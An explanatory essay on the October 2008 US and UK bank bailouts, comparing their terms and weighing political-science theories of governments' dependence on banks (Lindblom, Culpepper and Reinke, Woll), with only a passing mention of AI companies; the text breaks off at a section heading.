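# The 2008 bank bailouts and government dependence on critical firms, from banks to AI systems

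## How the US and UK rescued their banks in October 2008

In October 2008 the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom put public money into their largest banks to stop the banking system from collapsing. The US Treasury agreed to buy $125 billion of shares in nine firms. The UK Treasury agreed to buy £37 billion of shares in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and in Lloyds TSB and HBOS, which were about to merge. Both governments also lent heavily to banks and guaranteed some of their debts. Several banks were by then "too big to fail", meaning that their collapse would do so much damage that everyone expected the government to rescue them. The two governments faced the same panic and wanted much the same outcome, but they ended up with different terms, and political scientists have argued ever since about why. The argument now interests people who ask whether governments could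 come to depend on a few AI companies in a similar way.

### Why a bank failure spreads

A bank takes deposits that its customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. If many customers withdraw on the same day, even a bank with good loans runs out of cash, because it cannot demand early repayment of a 25-year mortgage. Depositors know this, so a rumour of trouble gives them good reason to withdraw their money first, and the rush can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

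By 2008, withdrawals by savers were only part of the danger to banks. *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system* (National Audit Office, 2009) describes how banks had come to rely on wholesale funding, meaning short and medium-term loans from other financial institutions that the borrower has to keep renewing. The gap between what UK banks had lent to customers and what they held in deposits peaked at £841 billion in 2008. Wholesale lenders can stop renewing loans overnight. Many of them are themselves banks, and a bank that doubts the others hoards its cash, leaving those that relied on it short. One measure of this doubt is the margin between LIBOR, the rate at which banks lent to each other, and the Bank of England's own rate. For three-month loans, the margin averaged about 0.1 percentage points over the ten years before the crisis and reached 1.7 in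 October 2008.

A bank can also fail because it has lost too much money. Its capital is what is left for the owners after subtracting what it owes from what it owns. Major UK banks had been operating with capital of four to nine per cent of their assets. The National Audit Office illustrated this with an imaginary bank that has £100 billion of assets, half of them loans, and £4 billion of capital. If the loans lose a tenth of their value, the bank loses £5 billion and owes £1 billion more than it owns. In practice it is hard to tell whether a bank has lost too much money or is only short of cash, because lenders who suspect losses stop lending, and a bank desperate for cash may have to sell assets at a loss.

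Bank failures also harm people who own no bank shares, because banks run the payment system. When a large bank stops operating, its customers cannot reach their wages or pay their suppliers, and the suppliers then miss payments of their own. RBS and HBOS together had a balance sheet of about £3 trillion, more than twice the UK's annual output. Using International Monetary Fund averages from past banking crises, Treasury officials estimated a loss of output of around £280 billion over four years. The auditors warned that losses in past crises had varied very widely, but they agreed with the officials that doing nothing was out of the question.

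### From Lehman's bankruptcy to the Washington meeting

The crisis began in the summer of 2007, when investors became alarmed about American sub-prime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) and stopped buying the securities that banks had made from them. In September 2007 depositors ran on Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, and the UK government nationalised it the following February. In March 2008 JPMorgan took over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. By then the UK authorities had listed their options for a bank in difficulty, from relaxing the rules to emergency loans, capital and finally public ownership, and they used most of them before the end of the year.

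On 15 September 2008 Lehman Brothers, a large US investment bank, filed for bankruptcy. The same day, Bank of America announced that it was buying Merrill Lynch, another investment bank. The US authorities rescued the insurer AIG on the 16th. Regulators closed Washington Mutual, a savings bank. The closure put pressure on Wachovia, which Wells Fargo eventually bought. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the last two big independent investment banks, applied to become ordinary bank holding companies.

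HBOS, Britain's largest mortgage lender, had worried officials since the previous autumn. On 16 September the Treasury considered telling HBOS that it would have to close to new business unless it found a private rescuer. That night Lloyds TSB agreed to take it over, and the government waived the competition rules that might have blocked the deal. The government's first response to a bank too big to fail was therefore to allow a larger one, which would hold about 30 per cent of the UK mortgage market, roughly twice the share of its nearest rival. On 29 September the government nationalised another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, and Abbey bought its branches and savings accounts.

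These measures were not enough, and on 1 October the Bank of England agreed to lend to HBOS in secret, up to £10 billion at first. Treasury papers from the time described RBS's capital position as reasonably strong. By 7 October RBS could not borrow what it needed either, and the Bank began lending to it in secret too. The loans peaked at £25.4 billion for HBOS and £36.6 billion for RBS, against more than £100 billion of collateral. The Treasury agreed to cover part of any loss the Bank made. It did not tell Parliament, or even the two committee chairs whom the rules allow it to tell in confidence.

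Meanwhile officials were considering whether to support the whole banking system by buying the banks' bad assets or by putting new capital into the banks. Valuing the assets would have taken months that some banks did not have, and overpaying would have passed the losses to taxpayers. The officials chose capital. On 8 October the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Alistair Darling, announced £50 billion of capital, guarantees for up to £250 billion of bank borrowing, and the expansion of an existing lending scheme to £200 billion. The government required each of eight institutions (Abbey, Barclays, HBOS, HSBC, Lloyds TSB, Nationwide, RBS and Standard Chartered) to raise capital from either the state or private investors. On 13 October it announced that RBS, Lloyds TSB and HBOS would take £37 billion from the state. Sir Fred Goodwin, the chief executive of RBS, stepped down the same day (Morningstar,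 *RBS, HBOS and Lloyds Get £37bn*, 2008).

The United States also decided to put state capital into its banks, but by a less direct route. Congress had just passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which gave the Treasury a $700 billion programme, and the Treasury had campaigned for it as a way to buy troubled mortgage assets. Within days the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, shifted towards injecting capital. On the evening of Sunday 12 October he summoned the chief executives of nine firms to Washington for the next day: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the officials who supervised the banks or insured their deposits joined him. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, by the political scientists Culpepper and Reinke, quotes the talking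 points for the meeting. Officials were to tell any bank that disliked the idea of state capital that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance".

All nine went along. The next day, in *U.S. Government Actions to Strengthen Market Stability* (2008), the U.S. Treasury announced a $250 billion facility and reported that nine large firms had already indicated that they intended to take half of it. Six days later, bank regulators described the programme as voluntary in the OCC's *Agencies Encourage Participation in Treasury's Capital Purchase Program* (2008). That seems fair for the smaller banks, which could choose whether to apply, but for the nine it is hard to reconcile with the talking points.

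### Three kinds of support

Both packages combined liquidity support, debt guarantees and recapitalisation. Bankers welcomed the loans and the guarantees and mostly hated the capital.

Liquidity support gives a bank cash, or something it can turn into cash at once, in return for assets it cannot sell quickly. Under the UK's Special Liquidity Scheme, banks swapped mortgage-backed securities for Treasury bills for up to three years and paid a fee. The securities had to be worth well more than the bills, and the Bank of England revalued them daily and asked for more if their price fell. At the end of the swap, the bank took back its securities and bore any losses on them. The scheme lent £185 billion of bills. The nearest American equivalent, a Federal Reserve facility of up to $200 billion, lent by auction for 28 days at a time.

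A debt guarantee is a government promise to repay a bank's lenders if the bank cannot. An investor who would not lend to RBS for three years at any reasonable interest rate may do so if the Treasury guarantees the loan. The government collects a fee and pays out only if the bank defaults. If a UK bank had defaulted, the Treasury would have paid the lenders and become an unsecured creditor of the bank. The amount under UK guarantee peaked at just under £140 billion in May 2009.

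Loans and guarantees can keep a bank running for a time, but they do not replace capital it has lost. Recapitalisation does this by putting new money into the bank in exchange for shares. The bank does not have to repay this money on a fixed date, so it can use it to absorb losses. The shares can be ordinary shares, which carry votes and rank last for repayment if the bank fails, or preference shares, which pay a set dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything and usually carry no vote.

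Bankers preferred the other two kinds of help to selling new shares to the state. A guarantee leaves a bank's owners and managers in place. New shares reduce existing shareholders' stake in the bank, and when the state buys them, it becomes an owner that may want a say in pay and lending. Taking the money also marks a bank as weak, which Culpepper and Reinke call wearing a scarlet "B" for bailout. Jamie Dimon, who ran JP Morgan, told his board that the government's offer was "asymmetrically bad" for the bank. Goodwin kept insisting, wrongly, that RBS was only short of cash, though a chief executive in his position could be expected to say so.

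Because of the stigma, Darling and Paulson both initially wanted all their large banks to join their schemes, including those with no obvious need for capital. A bank that sought capital alone would have signalled to investors that its assets were worse than they thought. If every big bank did so at the same moment, investors would learn much less about any one of them. Paulson got all of his large banks to join, but Darling did not.

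### The terms side by side

Most of the figures here come from the National Audit Office's 2009 comparison of the two countries' schemes and from the US Treasury's announcement.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Capital on offer | $250bn | £50bn |
| Capital committed in October 2008 | $125bn to nine firms | £37bn: £20bn to RBS, £17bn to Lloyds TSB and HBOS |
| Who took part | All nine of the largest firms, strong and weak; smaller banks could apply | The weakest large banks; the other five institutions on the list raised capital elsewhere |
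| What the state bought | Non-voting preference shares | £28bn of ordinary shares, £9bn of preference shares |
| Dividend on preference shares | 5% for five years, then 9% | 12% |
| Warrants | Yes, over ordinary shares worth 15% of the investment | None |
| Management | All nine chief executives stayed | RBS chief executive left; government to appoint three directors at RBS and two at Lloyds |
| Pay | No "golden parachutes"; bonuses repayable if they rested on false accounts; boards to certify that top-five pay did not reward excessive risk | No cash bonuses for board members for 2008 |
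| Lending | No target | Lending to homeowners and small firms to stay at 2007 levels or above |
| Fee for debt guarantee | 0.5% to 1%, by length of loan | 0.5% plus a charge for each bank's own risk; about 1% to over 2% in all |

As the dividend row shows, the British rate was more than twice the American one, but the US government also took warrants. The European Commission, which had to approve the UK scheme under its state-aid rules, expected a rate "in the region of 12%", which the auditors noted was high by international standards. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Here the price was roughly that of late September 2008, and the right lasted ten years. If a bank took $25 billion, the most that any one bank could take according to Mondaq's *US Treasury Department's Capital Purchase Program*, the government would get warrants over $3.75 billion of its shares.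 These would be worth about $3.75 billion if the share price later doubled, and nothing if it never recovered. So the banks that came through well paid the most. The US charge for guarantees similarly favoured weaker banks, because it was the same for them as for strong ones.

The UK, by contrast, charged each bank a guarantee fee based on its risk. Officials judged that risk using the price of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure a lender against a particular bank's default. A reasonable argument for this approach is that it makes careless banks pay for their carelessness. The problem was that the British state was about to own large parts of the banks it was charging.

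The Treasury did not know at first how much of the banks it would own, because it had underwritten their ordinary shares, promising to buy whatever existing and new investors did not want. WealthBriefing reported that the price for RBS was 65.5 pence a share. The Chancellor's statement of 13 October, reproduced by the news service Mondo Visione, gave possible stakes of 63 per cent in RBS and about 44 per cent in the merged Lloyds. The state ended up with 58 per cent of RBS. In January 2009 the Treasury agreed to convert its preference shares into ordinary ones, to spare the banks the fixed 12 per cent dividend. This raised its stake in RBS to 70 per cent. Lloyds replaced its preference shares with money from shareholders, and the 12 per cent dividend was gone by the end of 2009.

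The British conditions on management were also somewhat weaker than they appeared. The government told Parliament that an arm's-length body would manage its shares on a fully commercial basis (Hansard, 2008), and UK company law does not let a director act for one shareholder, so the new board members could not take instructions from the Treasury. The lending condition was even weaker in practice. Targets had replaced it by late 2009, when auditors found that RBS was well behind on business lending. The only formal penalty was to refuse the bank further guarantees, which the government was unlikely to do to a bank it was trying to keep alive. Still, ministers in London could point to the departure of chief executives and the appointment of directors by the government, neither of which happened at any of the first nine American banks.

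Whether taxpayers in the end gained or lost is a separate matter, on which the estimates differ.

### The idea that governments depend on business

The political scientist Charles Lindblom set out a theory of why governments look after firms in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide what to make, whom to hire and where to invest. A government can forbid a company to do things, but it cannot order the company to build a factory, so it has to make building one worthwhile. Voters blame governments for unemployment, so ministers worry about what businesses want even before businesses lobby them. If ministers get it wrong, firms invest less and jobs disappear, which Lindblom called an "automatic punishing recoil". He concluded that business is in a different position from other interest groups, and that politics is not a fair contest among them all.

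The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar view from Marxist theory. He argued that state officials will protect business interests even if they are neither capitalists nor friends of capitalists, because they need tax revenue and a growing economy to stay in office.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein put the theory into a formal model in "Structural Dependence of the State on Capital" (1988) and found it half right. Once in force, a tax on the profits that shareholders take out and spend, but not on reinvested profits, can move a good deal of income to wage earners without reducing investment. But shareholders who expect the tax have a reason to avoid it by taking their money out early, so investment falls before the government has collected anything. On this account, a government is constrained largely by what investors expect it to do next.

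Later literature distinguishes two sources of influence. Structural power is the influence a firm has because the economy or the state relies on what it does. Instrumental power is the influence it gains through lobbying, donations, access to officials and the movement of staff between industry and government. Paulson had been chief executive of Goldman Sachs before he went to the Treasury. The rescue reflected instrumental power if that background made him more generous to Wall Street, and structural power if he would have rescued the banks anyway because payments would otherwise have stopped.

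*Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis* (Macartney, Howarth and James, 2020) collects the main objections to the structural view. It is odd that business spends so much on lobbying if governments bend to it automatically. Business also loses fairly often. And someone who sees only the final policy usually cannot tell which kind of power produced it, since either kind would give business what it wants. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who have some sympathy for the structural view, wrote that the fear of lost investment can set a government's agenda but "cannot tell governments what to do".

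Lindblom's theory only partly fits banks in a panic. Governments are especially dependent on banks then, because a payment system that stops does its damage in days, while a fall in investment takes years. But Lindblom's firms can choose whether to invest, and RBS had no such choice about collapsing. Being too big to fail therefore does not by itself give a bank a strong bargaining position. RBS was rescued because of its importance, but it depended on the Bank of England's cash and had almost no say over the terms. One observer told Culpepper and Reinke that Goodwin called the deal "a drive-by shooting, not a negotiation".

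Banks also depend on states. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, argues that scholars of business have mostly studied how states depend on banks. A bank that makes its money in one country needs that country's regulators not to interfere with it too much, so it is reluctant to defy them. Few people had reason to notice this before October 2008, when Wells Fargo, which did nearly all its business in the United States, took capital it did not want, and HSBC, which earned most of its profit outside Britain, turned the British government down.

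## Culpepper and Reinke: banks could refuse when they earned their money abroad

In a 2014 article in *Politics & Society*, Culpepper and Reinke argued that a healthy bank could refuse a bailout if it earned most of its revenue beyond the reach of the government offering it. The British government wanted every large bank in its scheme, but HSBC was able to stay out. Wells Fargo and JP Morgan also seemed healthy and did not want the money, but they earned most of their revenue in America and could not refuse the US government. Culpepper and Reinke saw this as evidence of Washington's power over the banks, whereas many people had taken the rescue's gentle treatment of the nine firms and their chief executives as proof that Wall Street ran Washington.

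### Automatic and intentional power

Earlier writers had mostly treated structural power as automatic and instrumental power as something firms actively use. Culpepper and Reinke separate the familiar distinction between these two sources of influence from the question of whether anyone at the firm has to act, which gives four combinations.

| | Automatic | Intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Officials expect firms to invest less if a policy hurts them, so they change the policy in advance | A firm tells the government that it will not go along with a plan, and can afford to mean it |
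| Instrumental | Officials who used to work in an industry already see problems as its managers do | A firm lobbies, gives money to campaigns or asks ministers for favours |

Scholars had largely overlooked the combination in the top right-hand corner, or had misclassified it. A researcher who assumes that structural power is always automatic will treat a bank's managers rejecting a plan in a meeting with ministers as lobbying, and will look for donations and old friendships. HSBC could refuse the Treasury without either because its business would go on making money even if the Treasury was angry with it.

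Recognising this kind of power also makes structural power easier to study. Threats made in meetings have witnesses, while an official may drop a plan for fear of upsetting investors and leave no evidence of it. But it also makes structural power harder to distinguish from instrumental power, because a bank needs access to the minister before it can threaten him, and HSBC could get that access more easily than a small firm with equally good alternatives.

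### The outside option

A firm's outside option, a term from bargaining theory, is what it would have left if it refused the government's offer. An employee with another job offer is more likely to get a raise because they have a better outside option. In October 2008, the value of a bank's outside option depended on whether it could survive without the state's money and on what its regulator would do to it if it refused.

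Many banks could not refuse government help because they needed it to survive. RBS, for example, would have run out of cash within days. Citigroup earned a great deal abroad, but this did not help it in October 2008 because it needed the capital. Culpepper and Reinke's theory therefore applies only to banks that were healthy enough to refuse.

For those banks, the regulator mattered more. A bank that defies its government in October still has to deal with the same supervisors for decades. They can make it hold more capital, which lowers its return on equity, hold up a merger, or inspect its books more often. These measures mainly affect the bank's business in that country, so they can reach all the future profits of a bank that operates only there, but leave largely untouched four-fifths of the profits of a bank that does a fifth of its business there.

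The government's leverage therefore comes from the bank's dependence on the country. In a summary of the article for the London School of Economics, Culpepper describes structural power as a relationship of "mutual dependence". He writes that HSBC was strong because Britain was a small part of its business, not because HSBC was a large part of Britain's economy. This differs from Lindblom's account, since HSBC did not have to threaten to close any British branches.

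The same reasoning should apply when the government and the bank are from different countries. Culpepper cites Patrick Emmenegger's research on Swiss banking secrecy, which shows how one state can discipline another country's banks. Several Swiss banks needed access to American customers and markets, which gave US authorities leverage over them. Culpepper also insists that structural power does not determine the outcome. A government can fail to notice its leverage or be too cautious to use it.

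### How Paulson got nine banks to agree

Culpepper and Reinke rely on memoirs, official documents and interviews with people who took part in the rescues. The American documents are their best evidence, because officials wrote them before the meeting of 13 October and did not expect the public to read them. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, asked for them under the Freedom of Information Act three days after the meeting. The Treasury replied the following February that it had none. By then the group had sued, and it eventually got the documents, including the "CEO Talking Points" prepared for Paulson.

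According to his talking points, Paulson was to tell the nine firms that they "must be central to any solution" (International Business Times, *Paulson in 2008 told bank CEOs they would be forced to accept*). The healthy banks were included to remove the stigma for the others, as a reporter explained in a radio interview that WVIA (2008) published two days after the meeting. Paulson did not rely on this appeal to the common good. He was also to warn that staying out would leave a bank "vulnerable and exposed" (CNN, *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout*, 2009).

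Two threats backed that warning. The regulator could require the bank to take the capital anyway, and the Treasury was offering a debt guarantee in the same package. Reason's *Paulson/Bernanke to Banks* quotes the instruction to the banks as "Your firms need to agree to both." A bank that turned down the capital might therefore have had to borrow without a guarantee while its rivals borrowed with one. In October 2008 this could have seriously damaged even a sound bank, wherever it earned its money. A government that controls the terms of emergency support has some leverage over any bank that may need it.

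The bankers had no idea what Paulson was going to propose, according to the newspaper reports collected in Time's *Dick Kovacevich was furious. John Mack didn't say much*. Some expected a briefing or a voluntary scheme. Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, made the main objection, saying that his bank had kept out of the mortgage trouble on Wall Street. *Riders on the storm* (Lashinsky, 2009), a magazine profile of Wells Fargo, gives the fullest account of what followed. Kovacevich told Paulson that forcing money on healthy banks would make investors doubt them and encourage other industries to expect a bailout. Someone who was in the room told Lashinsky that Paulson replied by pointing out that the banks' regulators were present. Paulson then said that any bank that refused would get a call the next day telling it that it was short of capital and would not be able to raise any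 privately.

Kovacevich took the money. The chief executives wrote their firms' names and the amounts by hand on commitment forms that day, according to Judicial Watch. Wells Fargo's form was for $25 billion.

Accounts of the threat differ. Lashinsky names the two regulators as John Dugan, the Comptroller of the Currency, and Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In a speech at Stanford reported by Future of Capitalism's *Kovacevich TARP Story* (2012), Kovacevich remembered Paulson turning to Bernanke and saying that the Federal Reserve chairman would declare the bank short of capital on Monday morning. The meeting was on a Monday afternoon, so he probably misremembered the details. But in both versions Paulson said the regulator would declare Wells Fargo undercapitalised if it refused, and this matches the written talking points, so it is hard to doubt that he made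 the threat.

It is less certain that the threat worked because Wells Fargo earned all its money in the United States. The bank had just agreed to buy Wachovia for about $15 billion, and Lashinsky argues that this made it unusually vulnerable, because it needed the government's approval and had to raise money from investors to complete the purchase. He seems to be wrong about at least part of the approval, since the Federal Reserve (2009) had approved the deal by an order dated 12 October, the day before the meeting. But Wells Fargo still had to raise the money, which would have been much harder if its regulator had publicly said that it lacked capital. It eventually raised $12.6 billion, against a target of up to $20 billion.

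The Federal Reserve's order also shows how much a domestic bank can depend on its regulator's judgement. US law barred the Federal Reserve from approving an interstate purchase that gave one company more than 10 per cent of the country's insured deposits. On the latest complete figures, from June 2008, the merged bank would have held 10.116 per cent. The Federal Reserve reasoned that total deposits had grown since June, and that growth of 1.62 per cent would bring the bank under the limit. It had evidence that deposits at commercial banks had grown by about 3.9 per cent. Wells Fargo promised to shed any excess by the end of the year, and the Federal Reserve waived the usual public notice because of the emergency. This was not improper, but a less friendly regulator could have waited for the final figures.

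The merger and home-market explanations overlap, because a bank that wants to grow inside one country keeps needing things from that country's authorities. They differ over a domestic bank with no merger under way. Lashinsky's account gives no strong reason for such a bank to give in, but Culpepper and Reinke expect it to. JP Morgan's case is some help in deciding between them, since Dimon thought the offer was bad but accepted it the same day.

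Wells Fargo may also have been less healthy than Kovacevich said. On the day it completed the purchase of Wachovia, it wrote down $37 billion of a $94 billion portfolio of Wachovia's loans. This left its tangible common equity, a strict measure of a bank's capital, at 2.7 per cent of its assets, when many investors considered 3 per cent the minimum. It later cut its dividend by 85 per cent. According to the business newspaper IBJ, an official report criticised the government for describing all nine firms as healthy, Merrill Lynch included. If Wells Fargo needed the capital, its acceptance is weak evidence of regulators' power. Kovacevich has good reason to say he was forced, since that implies his bank was sound. But the 2.7 per cent figure includes the losses from Wachovia, and Wells Fargo on its own had looked much stronger in October.

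### How HSBC stayed out

HSBC had its headquarters in London, though Culpepper calls it a bank based in Asia. British regulators were therefore responsible for supervising the whole group, but most of its profits came from outside Britain, above all from Asia. It also held more in customer deposits than it had lent out, so it did not depend on the wholesale markets, where RBS and HBOS were struggling to borrow.

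When the Treasury pressed it to join the scheme, HSBC threatened to sue. A public fight with the strongest British bank would have been disastrous in the second week of October 2008, when the government was trying to persuade the world that it had the banking system under control. HSBC could risk the quarrel because anything British regulators did afterwards would have affected only about a fifth of its business. Wells Fargo lacked that protection and never went to court.

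The scheme that Darling announced on 8 October therefore allowed banks to raise their capital privately. HSBC moved £750 million from its parent company into its British bank, so its shareholders gave up no control and it took on no government directors. Culpepper and Reinke conclude that HSBC wrecked the government's preferred plan.

Barclays also avoided state capital, but it could not simply move its own money around as HSBC had. It raised several billion pounds, mostly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, to avoid having the British state as a shareholder. Because it relied on foreign investors rather than foreign markets, Barclays is a poor test of the theory about home revenue. The Treasury might well have got Barclays to take state capital if it had insisted that every bank do so, but it was no longer insisting once HSBC had refused. Nationwide, a mutually owned lender that did almost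 all its business in Britain, is also a poor test, because it stayed out of state ownership without having to defy the government.

HSBC's refusal thus allowed several other banks to stay out of the rescue too. The Treasury put its money only into banks that were in serious trouble, so it could not earn much from the recovery of the strong ones. This affected what the rescue cost taxpayers.

The evidence is weaker for Britain than for the United States, where there is a script written before the meeting. For Britain, Culpepper and Reinke rely more on what participants said afterwards, and officials who had failed to get HSBC to join the bailout had a reason to describe it as impossible to persuade. British officials may also have given up sooner than Paulson would have. HSBC's threat to sue shows that it was prepared to resist, but not how much pressure the government was willing to apply.

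### France and Germany

Culpepper and Reinke add France and Germany, each of which had at least one large bank in better shape than the others. In France, the six largest banks all took state capital in October 2008, including BNP Paribas, which could probably have managed without it. Germany set up a rescue fund and let banks decide whether to apply. Commerzbank, the second-largest private bank, eventually took capital from the fund, but Deutsche Bank, the largest, did not. Its chief executive, Josef Ackermann, made it known that he would be ashamed to take the state's money. The table gives the share of revenue each of the healthier banks earned at home.

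| Bank | Home country | Share of revenue earned at home | Took state capital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | United States | 100% | Yes |
| JP Morgan | United States | 75% | Yes |
| BNP Paribas | France | 47% | Yes |
| Deutsche Bank | Germany | 27% | No |
| HSBC | United Kingdom | 22% | No |

The three banks with the largest home shares took the money and the two with the smallest did not. Standard Chartered, which was not one of the five, also fits this pattern. It was based in London, did most of its business in Asia and Africa, and took no state capital.

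In their abstract, Culpepper and Reinke attribute HSBC's refusal to its earning most of its revenue outside the United Kingdom. BNP Paribas took the money even though it also earned most of its revenue abroad, and one could reasonably have predicted from the theory that it would refuse. Culpepper and Reinke can answer that the 47 per cent it earned in France was still a lot to put at risk, and more than twice HSBC's domestic share. But the theory did not specify in advance how large a domestic share would keep a bank from refusing. The French state also has long-standing ties to its large banks, which may have made a joint solution easier there for reasons unrelated to revenue.

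### How much five banks can prove

A small model makes the reasoning exact and shows how little the table can settle. It is a simplification for illustration and does not come from Culpepper and Reinke. Suppose that accepting state capital costs a healthy bank's owners some fraction *c* of the value of the firm, through dividends, dilution of their shares and interference. Suppose that refusing leads the regulator to take away a fraction *p* of the bank's future profits at home, and nothing from its profits abroad. If a share *h* of the bank's profits comes from home, and its value is in proportion to its profits, then refusing costs *p* × *h* of the firm. The bank refuses when accepting would cost more:

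*c* > *p* × *h*, or equivalently *h* < *c* / *p*.

Suppose accepting costs a bank 4 per cent of its value, and the penalty for refusing is 10 per cent of its home profits. If we use revenue shares in place of profit shares, refusing would cost Wells Fargo 10 per cent of its value, JP Morgan 7.5 per cent and BNP Paribas 4.7 per cent. These are all more than 4 per cent, so the three banks accept. Refusing would cost Deutsche Bank 2.7 per cent and HSBC 2.2 per cent, so they refuse. The model predicts that a bank refuses when its home share is below 40 per cent, which matches what all five banks did.

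This result is less impressive than it looks, because nobody measured the 4 and the 10. Only their ratio matters, and any ratio between 27 and 47 per cent gives the same result. A cost of 1 per cent with a penalty of 3 per cent would work, and so would a cost of 12 per cent with a penalty of 40. In the first case regulators barely hurt a disobedient bank, and in the second they come close to ruining its domestic business. We can't tell from the pattern in the table which is closer to the truth.

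The pattern could also be a coincidence. An irrelevant characteristic would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three banks that took the money above the other two, because there are ten ways to choose three banks from five. Wells Fargo and JP Morgan also hardly count as separate cases, since they heard the same ultimatum at the same meeting. If the cases are countries instead, two got their healthy banks to take part and two did not, which raises the chance to one in six. A researcher who knows the outcome and can choose from many characteristics will easily find one that fits.

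Reinke's doctoral thesis, which Culpepper supervised, covers more countries, but its statistical tests concern the size of bailouts, not whether a healthy bank can refuse one. Few governments in 2008 tried to force a healthy bank to take capital.

The stronger evidence is about how the decisions were made. Paulson's officials planned to threaten the banks with their regulators, and Paulson made the threat. Kovacevich says this is why he gave in. HSBC, facing a similar request, answered with a threat of its own. These facts fit the theory closely and would support it even without the table. They do not show that a bank in HSBC's position would always win, or that the size of its foreign business was the only thing that let HSBC win.

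### Other reasons HSBC might have refused

The most obvious alternative explanation is that HSBC turned down a worse deal, since the British government asked for a dividend of 12 per cent and the American government for 5. In the model, doubling the cost of accepting to 8 per cent of the firm's value raises the home share above which a bank accepts to 80 per cent. JP Morgan, at 75 per cent, would then have refused too, and only Wells Fargo of the five would have accepted.

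The order of events counts against this. The government had already left banks a way out on 8 October, and the 12 per cent rate came with the detailed terms on the 13th. The terms may also have depended on which banks took part, rather than the reverse. Paulson wanted strong banks to join, so he had to offer terms they would accept. Once HSBC was out, the British Treasury was dealing mainly with banks that had no alternative, and had little reason to be generous. The European Commission also preferred a high rate. Still, HSBC could guess that state capital would be expensive, and nobody knows what it would have done if Darling had offered it Paulson's terms at the start.

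Another objection is that British regulators lacked the legal power to force a solvent bank to take public money. If so, the penalty in the model was small for every bank in Britain, and how much a bank earned at home did not affect its choice. For example, with a penalty of 3 per cent of home profits and a cost of 4 per cent, even a bank that earned everything in Britain would refuse.

But the American scheme was also voluntary in law. Paulson had no power to order a bank to sell him shares, though regulators could decide that a bank did not hold enough capital. British regulators could do the same, and they did in effect require all eight institutions to raise more, but they could not dictate where the money came from once HSBC was ready to go to court. An American bank could have challenged a finding that it was undercapitalised. Wells Fargo would have had an arguable case, at least before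 it absorbed Wachovia, but it did not try. Culpepper and Reinke argue that a legal right is less useful to a firm that will need the regulator's goodwill for the next thirty years. The objection still has some force, because the difference in law may have been real and would have pushed in the same direction, and four countries are too few to separate the two effects.

Some people attribute the difference to skill. Paulson knew most of the men in the room from his banking career and understood how they would react, while British officials had less experience in banking. Culpepper replies that the two governments wanted the same thing. British ministers also understood the problem quickly. Five days before the meeting in Washington, the British government announced that it would put capital into its banks. It also had ministers with experience in finance. Paul Myners, a former fund manager,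 had just become a Treasury minister, and Shriti Vadera, a former investment banker, was another minister working on the rescue. Expertise may do more to explain the details of the contracts, such as the American warrants, although the British government's ordinary shares would also have risen in value if the banks had recovered.

The last main objection is that Britain's banking system was more concentrated than America's, and that a few very large banks can resist a government more easily than many smaller ones. If so, concentration should have helped RBS and Lloyds too, but the state ended up owning large parts of both. France and Germany do not fit this explanation either. A handful of banks dominate French banking, and all of them took part in the French scheme. German banking is much less concentrated, with hundreds of local savings banks and co-operatives, yet Deutsche Bank stayed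 out.

Concentration might also matter by making it easier for banks to organise a rescue among themselves. Woll (2016) centres her account of the same bailouts on banks' failure to do so.

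## Woll: banks gained by failing to act together

The political scientist Cornelia Woll looks at each country's banks as a group, whereas Culpepper and Reinke look at single banks. In *The Power of Inaction* (2014), she compares the rescues in six countries, drawing on interviews with bankers, lawmakers and others who took part. She thinks structural power explains why all six governments rescued their banks, since none could let credit and payments stop. But she thinks it can't explain who paid, because banks were indispensable in all six. She argues that banks paid a share where they organised a joint response, and that taxpayers carried nearly all the risk where they did not.

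Most theories of interest groups imply that an industry gets more from the government if it organises. The economist Mancur Olson, on whose work Woll builds, argued that large groups struggle to do so because each member hopes to benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. But in October 2008 the banks would have been organising to help pay for a rescue. Every bank gains when the banking system survives, but propping up a rival costs money, and a bank that contributes nothing gains just as much if the government steps in.

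Governments therefore had to do the organising themselves. Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, says their ideal was something like the 1998 rescue in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together a group of private firms to save Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund.

### The game of chicken

Woll compares the negotiations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. In a bank rescue, swerving means paying for the rescue, and the crash is a collapse of the banking system. Jensen's *Comment on The Power of Inaction by Cornelia Woll* (2016) gives the standard version of the game with made-up payoffs, listing the banks' payoff first in each cell and the state's second.

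| | State pays | State refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks pay** | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| **Banks refuse** | 5, −5 | −10, −10 |

If the banks expect the state to pay, they do better by refusing, which gives them 5 rather than 0. If they expect the state to refuse, they do better by paying, because they lose 5 rather than 10. The same is true for the state. There are thus two stable outcomes, in each of which one side pays and the other doesn't, and the payoffs alone don't determine which will happen. A side wins by convincing the other that it will not swerve, as a driver could by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

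A disorganised industry is like the driver without a steering wheel. If no association can commit its members, and each bank will pay only if the others do, the finance minister has nobody to make a deal with. The banks also know that the minister cannot allow a crash. Woll concludes that "their best strategy is to be uncoordinated" (quoted in Reinke 2016, *The Power of Banks and Governments*). She expects banks to give up this strategy if each believes the others will pay, if they remember an earlier crisis and if they can easily talk to one another.

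### Three pairs of countries

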